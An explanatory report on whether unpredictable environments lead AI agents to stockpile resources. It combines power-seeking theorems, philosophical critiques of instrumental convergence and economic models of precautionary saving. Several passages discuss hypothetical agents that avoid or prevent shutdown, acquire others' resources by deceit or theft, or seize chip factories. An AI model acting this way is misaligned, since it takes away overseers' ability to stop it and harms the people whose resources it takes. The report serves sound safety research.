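# Does Environmental Uncertainty Drive AI Agents to Stockpile General-Purpose Resources?

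## What the question is, and six kinds of uncertainty

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through a series of actions, and most need resources such as money, computing time, energy and storage. These resources are general-purpose because the same dollar or hour of computing can serve many different tasks. Writers on AI safety have argued since the 2000s that capable agents would tend to gather such resources almost regardless of their goals. This report asks a narrower question, which is whether agents gather more of them when their environment is less predictable. If so, fluctuating budgets and unreliable tools would lead agents to gather more resources, and making conditions steadier would be a safety measure. Economists asked much the same question about households long before it was asked about software.

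Suppose an agent holds 10 compute credits on Monday morning. It can spend them on Monday's tasks or keep some for Tuesday, when a new allowance arrives. After Tuesday the project ends and leftover credits are worthless. The agent does the most valuable tasks first, so the tenth credit it spends in a day produces less value than the first. If Tuesday is certain to bring another 10 credits and the same sort of tasks, the agent has no reason to save any. If Tuesday's allowance is instead equally likely to be 5 or 15, the average is still 10, but whether the agent should save a credit or two depends on the exact shape of the curve that relates credits spent to value produced. The theory of saving deals with this question.

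### Agents, rewards and chance

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, here the value of the tasks finished that day. The *state* is the agent's situation, here the day, the number of credits it holds, and the tasks waiting. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "spend everything" or "keep two credits on Mondays".

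A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of such a problem. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the rewards, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to what happens next. In a deterministic environment, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. In a stochastic environment, it can lead to different next states, each with some probability. For example, if the agent keeps 2 credits on Monday, it will have either 7 or 17 on Tuesday, each with probability one half.

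The discount factor, written γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The agent's *return* is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. With γ = 0, the agent is myopic and would spend all 10 credits on Monday regardless of what Tuesday held. Murphy also interprets the discount factor as an assumption that the interaction ends at the next step with probability 1 − γ. Under that assumption, an agent with γ = 0.95 has a horizon of about 20 steps.

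The agent maximises the *expected* return, which is the average return over all the ways that chance might turn out. Swings in its budget can still matter, because rewards need not be proportional to credits. If a 5-credit day loses more value than a 15-credit day gains, the swing lowers the expected return, and the agent has a reason to guard against it.

Designers who know all the probabilities and rewards of a small MDP can compute its optimal policy. Usually they don't know them, so the agent has to learn a policy from experience, and that policy may fall well short of the optimum. Many agents have no explicit reward for handling credits. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a common design in which a user states an objective in ordinary language and a language model draws up the plan. Most of the theory in this area concerns optimal choices,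 so experiments are needed to find out how closely a given trained system's behaviour matches them.

### The claim that most goals call for resources

The worry about acquisitive AI rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and that acquiring resources was one of them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play better, as they would help with almost any goal, so without careful design it would try to get them.

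*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the thesis its usual form. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain "convergent" instrumental values, because attaining them would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom was uneasy with the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people do not have a drive to file their tax returns, though doing so helps with most of what they want.

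Researchers disagree about how much this predicts. Bostrom allowed that agents without easy ways of acquiring resources, or with equally strong competitors, may often find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned a version of the claim into theorems about Markov decision processes (MDPs). According to Tarsney, the philosopher Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals converge but denies that power is one of them, while the philosopher Thorstad argues that the formal results don't establish what their proponents want. Tarsney thinks the claim is at least partly true but may predict little, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals.

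The instrumental convergence thesis is that resources stay useful as an agent's goal varies. The question here is whether an agent with a fixed goal changes how many resources it holds when its environment becomes less predictable. The thesis could be entirely right and leave this question open, because resources could be useful for nearly every goal while the best amount to hold stays the same however predictable the environment is.

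Bostrom comes close to the second question in two passages. In one, he observes that a powerful agent could put spare resources into backup systems and defences. In the other, he imagines an agent whose whole goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it has made 32 and that they meet the specification. The agent has a use for the extra resources because it is still in doubt. But the argument works only if the agent gives up nothing it cares about to acquire them. Each further check is worth less than the last, so the agent would eventually stop if it had to give up even a little, as it would in most real deployments.

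### Six things an agent may not know

"Uncertainty" covers several conditions that can have opposite effects on saving. Sandmo (1970), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions*, opens with two economists who seem to disagree. Kenneth Boulding expected a man with an uncertain job to save more than a man with a safe one. Alfred Marshall blamed the thriftlessness of earlier times on insecurity, because peasants who had seen a stronger neighbour take someone's savings learned to enjoy what they had while they had it. Sandmo explains that they were discussing different risks. Boulding's worker doesn't know what he will earn, and his savings are the one part of his future he can count on. Marshall's peasant could have his savings taken, so saving more exposes him to a larger loss.

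Economists call these income risk and capital risk, but for an AI agent, *supply risk* and *stock risk* are more natural names. Supply risk is uncertainty about how much of a resource will arrive later, as with the allowance of 5 or 15 credits. Stock risk is uncertainty about whether the agent will keep the resources it already has and whether they will hold their value, as when the provider sometimes cancels unspent credits at midnight.

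*Need risk* is uncertainty about what the agent's work will require. The agent may know Tuesday's allowance but not Tuesday's work, which might be a few short translations or a data analysis that takes 15 credits and a lot of storage. It may be unsure how much it will need, or which kind of resource. Uncertainty about the kind affects what the agent should hold as well as how much.

*Termination risk* is the chance that someone stops the agent before it can use what it has saved. If the operator may close the project on Monday night, credits saved for Tuesday may go unused. Under Murphy's reading of the discount factor, a higher chance of being stopped means a lower γ, and so less weight on anything the savings could buy. This assumes that the agent takes the chance of shutdown as given. An agent that can influence whether the operator shuts it down might spend resources on preventing the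 shutdown.

*Control noise* is randomness in whether an action has its intended effect. For example, an agent might pay one credit to call a search tool and get nothing back one time in five. It may then have reason to keep spare credits for retries, but each credit also buys less on average.

All of these can come with known odds. *Model uncertainty* is not knowing the odds, or knowing that they may change. Suppose the agent has no idea how often the allowance is 15 rather than 5. Murphy describes the textbook treatment, in which the agent holds a belief about the unknown probability and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. If it starts out treating every probability as equally likely and then sees three generous days and one lean one, its estimate of the chance of a generous day becomes (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two thirds. More days sharpen the estimate but don't reduce the remaining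 supply risk, since even an agent that knows a coin is fair can't predict the next toss. Model uncertainty can also be a reason to spend, because an agent learns the odds by trying things out. If the provider changes its policy without notice, the old observations become misleading.

Volatility, meaning how often and how far conditions change, is different from uncertainty. An allowance that alternates between 5 and 15 credits a day on a published schedule is volatile but entirely predictable. An agent on that schedule would still save credits from 15-credit days for 5-credit days, so saving in a volatile environment is not by itself evidence of a response to risk.

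### Harsher or less predictable?

Suppose an experimenter replaces the steady allowance of 10 credits with a coin toss between 0 and 10, and the agent then keeps more on Monday. This result is ambiguous because the change made the allowance random and also lowered its average to 5. An agent that was certain to get 5 on Tuesday would save too, to spread its credits more evenly over the two days. Many natural ways of making an environment unpredictable also make it poorer.

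A fair test needs what economists call a mean-preserving spread, a change that makes outcomes more variable without changing their average. Sandmo shows how to build one. An income of 10 or 20, equally likely, has a mean of 15 and a variance of 25. Multiplying both figures by 1.2 gives 12 or 24, which raises the variance to 36 but also raises the mean to 18. Subtracting 3 from each then gives 9 or 21, which brings the mean back to 15 and keeps the variance at 36.

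Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved that three general definitions of "more variable" are equivalent for prospects with the same mean. By the first, the riskier prospect has the same distribution as the safer one plus noise that averages zero whatever the safer one yields. By the second, it results from applying a series of mean-preserving spreads to the safer one, each of which shifts probability from the middle to the tails without changing the mean. By the third, no risk-averse person would prefer it to the safer one. Having a larger variance is not equivalent to these. For example, an allowance of 11 credits that fails to arrive one day in eleven averages 10 credits a day, with a variance of 10. An allowance that is equally likely to be 6 or 14 credits also averages 10, but has a variance of 16. Neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other. An agent that needs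 5 credits a day for essential work, and gains nothing from more, does better with the second allowance because it never falls short. A study that ranked the two environments by variance would wrongly rate the first as safer for this agent.

The other kinds of uncertainty also need controls that match them on average. If unspent credits vanish half the time, a saved credit is worth half a credit on average, so the right control is a provider that always takes half of what the agent saves. If a tool costs 1 credit per call and fails one time in five, each success costs 1.25 credits on average, so the right control is a tool that always works and costs 1.25 credits. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of being shut down each day, it lasts ten days on average, so the right control is a fixed ten-day contract.

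### Three outcomes under one name

Stockpiling here means holding more of a resource than current tasks need, and giving something up now to do so. In the example, each credit the agent keeps leaves one of Monday's tasks undone. If holding a resource requires no sacrifice, a large balance may show only that the agent had nothing to spend it on.

The simplest form is a larger reserve, 4 credits kept where a calmer environment would have led the agent to keep 2.

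A reserve can become more flexible without becoming larger. Suppose an agent can hold either general credits or cheaper prepaid hours that work only for image generation. If it is unsure of tomorrow's tasks, it might trade its prepaid hours for general credits at a loss. Its reserve would then be worth less but better suited to unexpected tasks, so a measure of size alone would record the opposite of stockpiling. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is closer to flexibility than to a large balance. Their definition concerns the options open to the agent, whether or not anyone else loses any.

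The outcome that most worries people about power-seeking AI is control over resources that others need. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) predicts that an AI system will have a motive to get what others own by buying it, by deceit or theft, or by subduing or even killing the owners. An agent can build a bigger reserve without doing any of these things. Suppose an agent works in an office where ten agents share a pool of 100 credits. If it saves 3 credits from its own share of 10, nobody is worse off, and its saving is no evidence that it would take a credit from another agent's share. Another agent might claim 30 credits and spend them all by noon. It would have no reserve, but the others would have 20 fewer credits to use.

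## What power-seeking theorems say about unpredictable environments

The best-known mathematical case for AI power-seeking rests on a measure of how much an agent could achieve from a given state. Turner and colleagues call this measure POWER, and define it as an average over many goals that the agent might have:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state and R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state. V* is the highest expected return any policy can achieve from s under R. E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions.

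POWER at a state s is an average over reward functions. The value for each function is the best return available from s, minus R(s), multiplied by (1 − γ)/γ. R(s) is subtracted because it is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent had no control over. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a discounted sum over all later steps into an average reward per step.

Suppose that every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A permanently shut down agent stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can move to either of two states and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three states it is 3/4, and with n it is n/(n + 1). Each further option adds less than the one before, and the tenth adds less than 0.01. An agent that had to give up a lot to get the tenth option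 would usually do better without it.

The average in the formula represents an observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal. The agent has a single reward function, and the theorems concern policies that are optimal for it, given the true transition probabilities. Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with deterministic environments, where the agent faces no uncertainty but some states still have more POWER than others. A high POWER score therefore does not show that the agent is preparing for surprises.

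The same average can describe need risk if the agent doesn't yet know its task. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), studies a game in which a person tells the agent its objective only after it has begun to act. The agent's best strategy is to maximise its expected performance over all plausible objectives, so the agent itself has a reason to keep its options open until it learns more.

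### Why larger sets of options win more often

Suppose an agent can take one action that leads to outcome A or another that lets it choose among outcomes B, C and D, and it stays in whichever outcome it reaches. If its reward function gives 0.9 to A, 0.6 to B, 0.4 to C and 0.2 to D, it goes to A. Swapping the rewards of A and B makes it prefer the other action. The same swap works on any reward function that makes A the best outcome, and no two functions turn into the same one. So the reward functions that favour A can't outnumber those that favour B, C or D. In this example, there are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the outcomes, and the highest reward falls on A in 6 of them and on B, C or D in the other 18.

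Turner and colleagues prove a general version, which applies when one action's possibilities "contain a copy" of another's. This means that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns everything the agent could do after the second action into part of what it could do after the first. If some conditions on which states the agent can reach also hold, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second, which is what they mean by "most" reward functions. They weight every rearrangement equally, but acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions and that some rearrangements are more likely than others in practice.

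They prove similar results for POWER itself, but the action that leads to more POWER isn't always the one that most goals favour. In one of their examples, a first route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and a second to a state with 2/3, yet only a third of reward functions favour the first route. Both routes give access to the same two outcomes. The first also gives access to a third outcome but takes longer to reach the other two, so it is worth taking only if the third is the best. Stockpiling can be a detour of this kind, since it means giving something up now for options the agent may never use.

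Other results cover agents that maximise their average reward over the long run (γ = 1). Only where an agent ends up affects this average. Shutdown is one place to end up, and there are usually many others that an agent can reach only by staying active, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying away from the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

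In these results, the agent can avoid shutdown through its choice of action. Termination risk that it can't influence acts like a lower discount factor γ, which can weaken the agent's preference for keeping options open. At γ = 0, if rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, the agent is equally likely to take either branch of a fork, however many options lie beyond.

### Comparing a calm environment with a noisy one

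Each of these theorems compares two states, two actions, or two sets of long-run outcomes within a single MDP, so none compares a noisier environment with a calmer one. The theorems allow for chance, but the transition probabilities stay fixed. Turner and colleagues come closest to such a comparison when they show that POWER can't exceed the average reward of the best state in the environment. An agent attains this limit if it can reach any state in one step with certainty and stay there. Noise in the agent's actions therefore can't raise its POWER above what full and reliable control would give.

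A simple calculation shows what control noise does at the fork. It is an illustration and does not come from Turner and colleagues' paper. Give A, B, C and D independent rewards, uniform on 0 to 1. A is worth 1/2 on average and the best of B, C and D is worth 3/4. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so 3/4 of reward functions favour the larger set. Now suppose the agent can reliably pick a branch, but a share e of its choices among B, C and D goes wrong and lands it in one of the three at random. The larger set is then worth

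(1 − e) × 3/4 + e × 1/2 = 3/4 − e/4

on average, and its advantage over A is 0.25(1 − e).

The share of reward functions that favour the larger set is also 3/4 − e/4, because A's reward is uniform on 0 to 1 and so the probability that it falls below any value in that range equals that value. If one choice in five goes wrong, the advantage of the larger set falls from 0.25 to 0.20 and the share favouring it falls from 75 to 70 per cent. If every choice goes wrong, the advantage is zero and the share is 50 per cent. Control noise therefore makes the larger set less attractive, but only by lowering its average value. A reliable choice with a penalty that lowered the average value by the same amount would have the same effect.

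For some goals, even slight noise reverses the preference. Suppose an agent values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. With reliable control, it avoids A if A is the bad outcome and is otherwise indifferent between the branches. With any noise, it prefers A whenever the bad outcome is B, C or D, because choosing the larger set then carries an e/3 chance of the bad outcome. This is true in three of the four possible arrangements, so most arrangements now favour the smaller set.

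The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the noise violates its main condition. Action A leads to one outcome with certainty, but the agent can no longer reach B, C or D with certainty, so the larger set doesn't contain a copy of the smaller one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the condition behind their long-run results hard to satisfy, and leave sets that are "almost similar" to future work.

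One example in the power-seeking research involves model uncertainty, where an agent doesn't know its environment. The agent can enter a left-hand room with two possible outcomes or a right-hand room with three. In the left-hand room, half of the actions lead to each outcome. In the right-hand room, two of the outcomes each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number, and all the other actions lead to the third. An agent that knew everything would have more POWER in the right-hand room for most reward functions. But an agent that explores at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it can choose between more outcomes in the left-hand room.

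Turner and colleagues adapt POWER to agents that may not know the best possible policy by replacing that policy with the best one the agent knows. With uniform rewards, the adapted score at the starting point is 1/2 when the agent knows nothing, 3/4 when it can choose among the three easily found outcomes, and 5/6 when it can choose among all five. An agent in an unfamiliar environment can therefore gain a good deal of power by learning, without acquiring any resources.

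None of the theorems is about resources as such. A state in an MDP needs no internal parts, so no quantity in the mathematics represents how much money or energy the agent has. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results to conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They add that they don't yet formally understand when, or why, seeking POWER would disempower others.

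An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares includes resources explicitly. As Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the universe consists of separate regions, and at each step an agent divides its resources among them and saves whatever it doesn't spend. Roughly, the agent is willing to drain resources from any region it doesn't care about, and it strictly prefers to do so if it can use them better elsewhere. But the resources a region yields depend only on the region's state, the agent's action there and the amount it spends. The model includes no supply risk, so it can't show whether such risk would make the agent save more.

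Turner's dissertation extends the power-seeking results beyond optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures that designers can redirect towards different goals. It also shows that when more power is at stake, a larger share of the possible settings leads to power-seeking. Unpredictability could affect power-seeking by changing how much power is at stake, as in the fork, where control noise reduces that amount.

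### Power as readiness for a changing world

The theorems vary the goal and hold the environment fixed. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, argue that discussions of power-seeking have overlooked the reverse case, in which the goal is fixed and the environment changes. They distinguish three meanings of power:

- *Resource control power* is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions. The President of the United States has a great deal of it.
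- *Goal robust power* is being in a position to achieve one's own goal in many different circumstances.
- *Goal agnostic power* is being in a position to achieve a wide variety of goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which goal the agent has. Levinstein and Rushing cite Turner and colleagues for this idea.

Their main example of robustness is two people taking a bus to an airport, only one of whom has money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down. The money gives her power because it lets her change her plan. Similarly, a chess player who controls the centre in the opening can't predict her opponent's later moves but can respond to most of them. Someone who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home has little need for this kind of preparation.

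Levinstein and Rushing think instrumental convergence is plausible because any capable agent with a distant goal will need plans that survive surprises. They allow for exceptions, such as a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success. The agent must also be able to judge how its plans could fail and work backwards from its goal to what it needs.

This informal argument comes closer than the theorems to the claim that unpredictability leads agents to stockpile, but it doesn't separate risk from hardship. If the bus breaks down with probability p, taxi money that would save the trip has an expected value of p times the value of the trip. That is greatest when p is 1, when the traveller is certain the bus will fail. She has more reason to carry money as the bus gets less reliable, whether or not it also gets less predictable.

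Robustness also doesn't have to mean controlling resources. Levinstein and Rushing imagine an AI system whose goal is to calculate digits of π. It might seize chip factories, but it might do better by ensuring that an economy exists that can produce chips, improve their design and recover from disasters. Similarly, a mathematician would cross the street for $10 million because money is useful to her, but she might not give up years of mathematics to get rich. An agent's needs depend on its goal and on what it can already do. Levinstein and Rushing therefore recommend agnosticism about whether advanced AI would seek control on a dangerous scale, and put the probability at about 25 per cent.

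### Resources that help with every goal

Tarsney gives a more general account that doesn't rely on reward functions or discounting. He describes an agent's position by the set of *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes) available to it. He asks which of two positions an agent with randomly generated goals would choose. The goals come from a distribution that favours no outcome over another and allows every pattern of preferences except indifference between all outcomes. He defines four ways in which position X can give more power than position Y.

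| Relation | X gives more power than Y when | How often a random agent chooses X |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | More often than Y |
| Interiority | All of Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's set | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries after relabelling the outcomes, and more | At least as often as Y |
| Permuted interiority | All of Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's set after relabelling the outcomes | More often than Y |

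Interiority is the relation that matters most for general-purpose resources. It means that a resource expands the agent's options in every direction, so the agent can make whichever outcome it prefers more likely. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing power could have this effect. If so, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will want these resources, and will make some sacrifice or take some risk to get them. He calls this connection "a bit more tenuous" than those for survival and information, because the assumption that a resource helps with every possible end is a considerable idealisation.

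An agent will accept only so much risk to gain resources. Suppose its present position is worth 0.6 to it, a position with more resources is worth 0.7, and a failed attempt leaves it with 0. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below one in seven. The agent therefore has less reason to seek resources in environments where attempts fail more often.

The interiority relation also ranks reliable control above noisy control, though Tarsney doesn't make this comparison. An agent that can reliably choose among B, C and D can produce any probability mixture of the three. These mixtures form a triangle, with one outcome guaranteed at each corner. If a share e of the agent's choices goes wrong, the triangle shrinks towards its centre by that share and lies strictly inside the original. Any agent with a preference among the three outcomes would therefore choose reliable control.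 It would also give up something to get it, which could be a reason to acquire resources.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have to choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the others with a chance of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that finds all but one of the outcomes good prefers the first position, where it is certain of a good outcome instead of having a 5/6 chance. An agent that finds only one outcome good prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. To say which position is more powerful, an observer has to know something about the agent's goals. The same applies to reserves,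 since some protect mainly against the worst outcomes and others mainly improve the chance of the best.

### From useful to pursued

A resource can be useful to an agent without being worth the trouble of getting. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. He also imagines an AI agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

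Gallow assigns desires to an agent at random and asks which choices those desires would make rational. He finds biases towards preserving the agent's current desires, having more choices later, and leaving less to chance, but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

The bias against chance is directly relevant to control noise. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probabilities of its possible results, adding them up and taking the square root. An act with one certain result scores 1, and one with three equally likely results scores about 0.58. An act that spreads its probability over many results mixes good and bad ones, so an agent with random desires will usually find it middling. An act with a certain result is more likely to be the agent's favourite, and also more likely to be its least favourite. The more certain acts therefore have a higher chance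 of being the best when there are three or more to choose from, but not when there are only two. In Gallow's example with three acts, the chances are 38, 33 and 29 per cent, from most to least certain.

This result again compares acts within one decision. If only the act of acquiring resources became less predictable, the agent would be less likely to choose it. If noise reduced the scores of all the acts by the same proportion, the result would predict no change in the agent's choice.

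*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often conflate when arguing about AI risk. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. The third is that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He thinks arguments about catastrophe need the third claim, and the theorems don't establish it. Similarly, evidence that an agent keeps a larger reserve when its budget fluctuates would support at most the second claim.

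Thorstad also objects to the counting method. He replaces the shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' example with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, each representing something like counting sheep. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then designers would have an easy way to keep agents harmless. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are nearly all alike and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but thinks it abandons the counting argument, because the number of states in a branch would no longer indicate how attractive it is.

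He adds that we can learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its values. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would be just as simple mathematically, but he could not easily have ended up with them swapped. An agent's likely values depend on its training, which the theorems leave out.

An agent that prefers to keep its options open might still not want to disempower people. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. A bias towards having choices later also doesn't imply a bias towards making those choices as secure as possible.

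Tarsney, responding partly to Gallow and to Thorstad's 2024 paper, thinks the true part of the convergence thesis matters most for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position serves any goal better, so the lack of a complete ranking no longer matters much, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He expects the argument to predict much less about agents in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out other things, such as a quiet private life.

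Absolute power would also eliminate control noise. At the fork, an agent that has already taken the branch with B, C and D would gain e/4 on average by making its choices fully reliable, and this gain grows with the noise. Noise gives an agent less reason to collect options it can't use reliably, and more reason to make its actions reliable through backup tools or repeated attempts. Which effect is stronger depends on what the agent must give up to become reliable, which neither POWER nor Tarsney's relations measure.

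## Saving under uncertainty

Unlike the power-seeking theorems, economists' models of saving include a quantity of resources that an agent can spend or keep, and a way to make the agent's future riskier without changing its average outcome. The models also show when the two intuitions in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions* hold. Boulding's is that supply risk leads people to save more, and Marshall's is that stock risk leads them to save less.

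### Supply risk

Suppose an agent has 10 credits on Monday and will receive a further allowance, Y, on Tuesday, after which its project ends. Spending c credits in a day produces value u(c), which economists call utility. The agent values both days equally and earns no interest. If it saves s credits, it spends 10 − s on Monday and s + Y on Tuesday, so it chooses s to maximise

u(10 − s) + E[u(s + Y)]

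Marginal utility, written u′(c), is the value of one more credit to an agent that is already spending c. If an extra credit would be worth more on Tuesday, on average, than on Monday, the agent should save more. If it would be worth less, the agent should save less. At the best level of saving, the two are equal:

u′(10 − s) = E[u′(s + Y)]

Supply risk can therefore change saving only by changing the average marginal utility on Tuesday. Marginal utility normally falls as spending rises. If it falls steeply at first and then flattens out, its curve is convex, and a lean Tuesday raises the value of a credit by more than a generous Tuesday lowers it. Risk then raises the average, so the agent saves more. Leland (*Saving and Uncertainty*, 1968) and Sandmo established this link between precautionary saving and convex marginal utility.

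Suppose the agent has logarithmic utility, u(c) = ln c, so an extra credit is worth 1/c on a day when it spends c. If Tuesday's allowance is certain to be 4, the agent saves 3 credits on Monday and spends 7 each day. If the allowance is instead equally likely to be 0 or 8, saving 3 would leave the agent with either 3 or 11 credits on Tuesday. An extra credit would then be worth 0.21 on average on Tuesday, compared with 0.14 on Monday, so 3 is too little. If the agent saves 4, an extra credit is worth 1/6 on Monday and (1/4 + 1/12)/2 = 1/6 on average on Tuesday. The risk has raised its saving from 3 credits to 4, although the average allowance is the same.

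Uncertainty about how much the agent will need can have the same effect. If the agent is certain to receive 8 credits on Tuesday but may have to spend all 8 on a compulsory repair, it has either 0 or 8 left for other work, and again it saves 4. This example does not cover uncertainty about which kind of resource the agent will need.

### Prudence and risk aversion

An agent that dislikes risk, and would avoid it if it could, does not necessarily save more when its supply is uncertain. An agent is risk-averse in this sense if each extra credit is worth less than the one before, so that u″, the second derivative of utility, is negative. Whether it saves more under supply risk depends on the third derivative, u‴. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, called the tendency to prepare for risk *prudence* and measured it by −u‴/u″.

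All four agents below are risk-averse over the example's range of spending, but they respond to the same risk in three different ways. The figures are calculated from the condition above.

| Utility of spending c credits | Prudence | Saving if the allowance is 4 | Saving if it is 0 or 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/c | 3/c | 3 | 4.28 |
| ln c | 2/c | 3 | 4 |
| 20c − c²/2 (quadratic) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 400c − c³/3 | −1/c | 3 | 2.43 |

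The quadratic agent would pay to remove the risk, but the risk doesn't change how much it saves. Its marginal utility is a straight line, so a lean day raises the value of a credit by as much as a generous day lowers it. The last agent's marginal utility falls at an increasing rate as it spends more, so the risk leads it to save less. With linear utility, a credit is worth the same on any day before discounting, so the agent has no precautionary motive. If it discounts the future at all, it spends everything on Monday.

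Kimball also measured the size of the effect with the *precautionary premium*, the certain loss of later income that would change saving by as much as the risk does. For small risks, it is about half the variance multiplied by prudence. In the log example, the variance of the allowance is 16 and the agent spends 8 on Tuesday on average, so its prudence is 2/8 and the premium is 8 × 2/8 = 2 credits. The approximation is exact here, since an agent that was certain to receive 2 credits on Tuesday instead of 4 would also save 4. It saves only one extra credit because it spreads the loss of 2 over both days. Someone who saw only the agent's reserve couldn't tell whether its income had become less predictable or simply lower.

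The premium for avoiding risk differs from the precautionary premium. The log agent values having either 4 or 12 credits on Tuesday as much as having 6.93 for certain, so it would give up only 1.07 credits to remove the risk at that point. Kimball proved that the precautionary premium is larger whenever absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, that is, whenever richer agents would pay less to avoid a given risk. As a result, an agent that willingly buys full insurance then spends more straight away. In the example, the agent would pay up to 1.1 of Tuesday's credits for a guaranteed allowance of 4. Even at that price, it would save only 3.55 credits, compared with 4 without insurance.

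The log agent's prudence, 2/c, also falls as the agent gets richer. If it started with 100 credits instead of 10, the same risk would raise its saving from 48 to about 48.15. An unreliable allowance therefore raises saving most in agents with few other resources.

Sandmo's proof is more general than these examples, because it allows the value of Tuesday's spending to depend on Monday's. His main assumption is that an agent becomes more willing to gamble with Tuesday's spending as it moves spending from Monday to Tuesday. This assumption is plausible for people, which is one reason economists usually expect supply risk to increase saving, but it need not hold for an AI agent.

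### Stock risk

Now suppose the agent has 10 credits on Monday and receives no allowance on Tuesday. Overnight, the credits it saves are multiplied by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, so a saved credit still becomes one credit on average. Without this risk, an agent with any of the utility functions below would save 5 credits.

| Utility | Relative risk aversion | Saving under stock risk |
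|---|---|---|
| √c | 1/2 | 4.83 |
| ln c | 1 | 5.00 |
| −1/c | 2 | 5.36 |

Sandmo explains the pattern by two opposing effects. The *substitution effect* is a reason to spend more on Monday, because the risk of losing savings makes saving less attractive. The *income effect* is a reason to save more, because the agent could end up very poor on Tuesday. Which effect is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, which is roughly the percentage by which marginal utility falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The substitution effect is stronger if relative risk aversion is below 1, and the income effect is stronger if it is above 1. With log utility it equals 1, and the two effects cancel out.

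Saving raises the agent's average spending on Tuesday under both kinds of risk, but it adds to the variation in that spending only under stock risk. Prudence alone therefore doesn't determine how stock risk affects saving. The log agent is prudent, yet stock risk leaves its saving unchanged. The quadratic agent saves the same amount with or without supply risk, but in this example stock risk would reduce its saving from 5 to 4.44.

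Sandmo thinks Marshall's passage about the peasant describes only the substitution effect. The passage also combines risk with a lower average return, because theft makes saving less worthwhile even when it is predictable. The square-root agent saves 5 credits if nothing is taken, 3.33 if a provider always takes half of its savings, and 2 if the provider tosses a coin and takes either everything or nothing. The lower average therefore accounts for 1.67 of the 3-credit drop, and the risk for 1.33.

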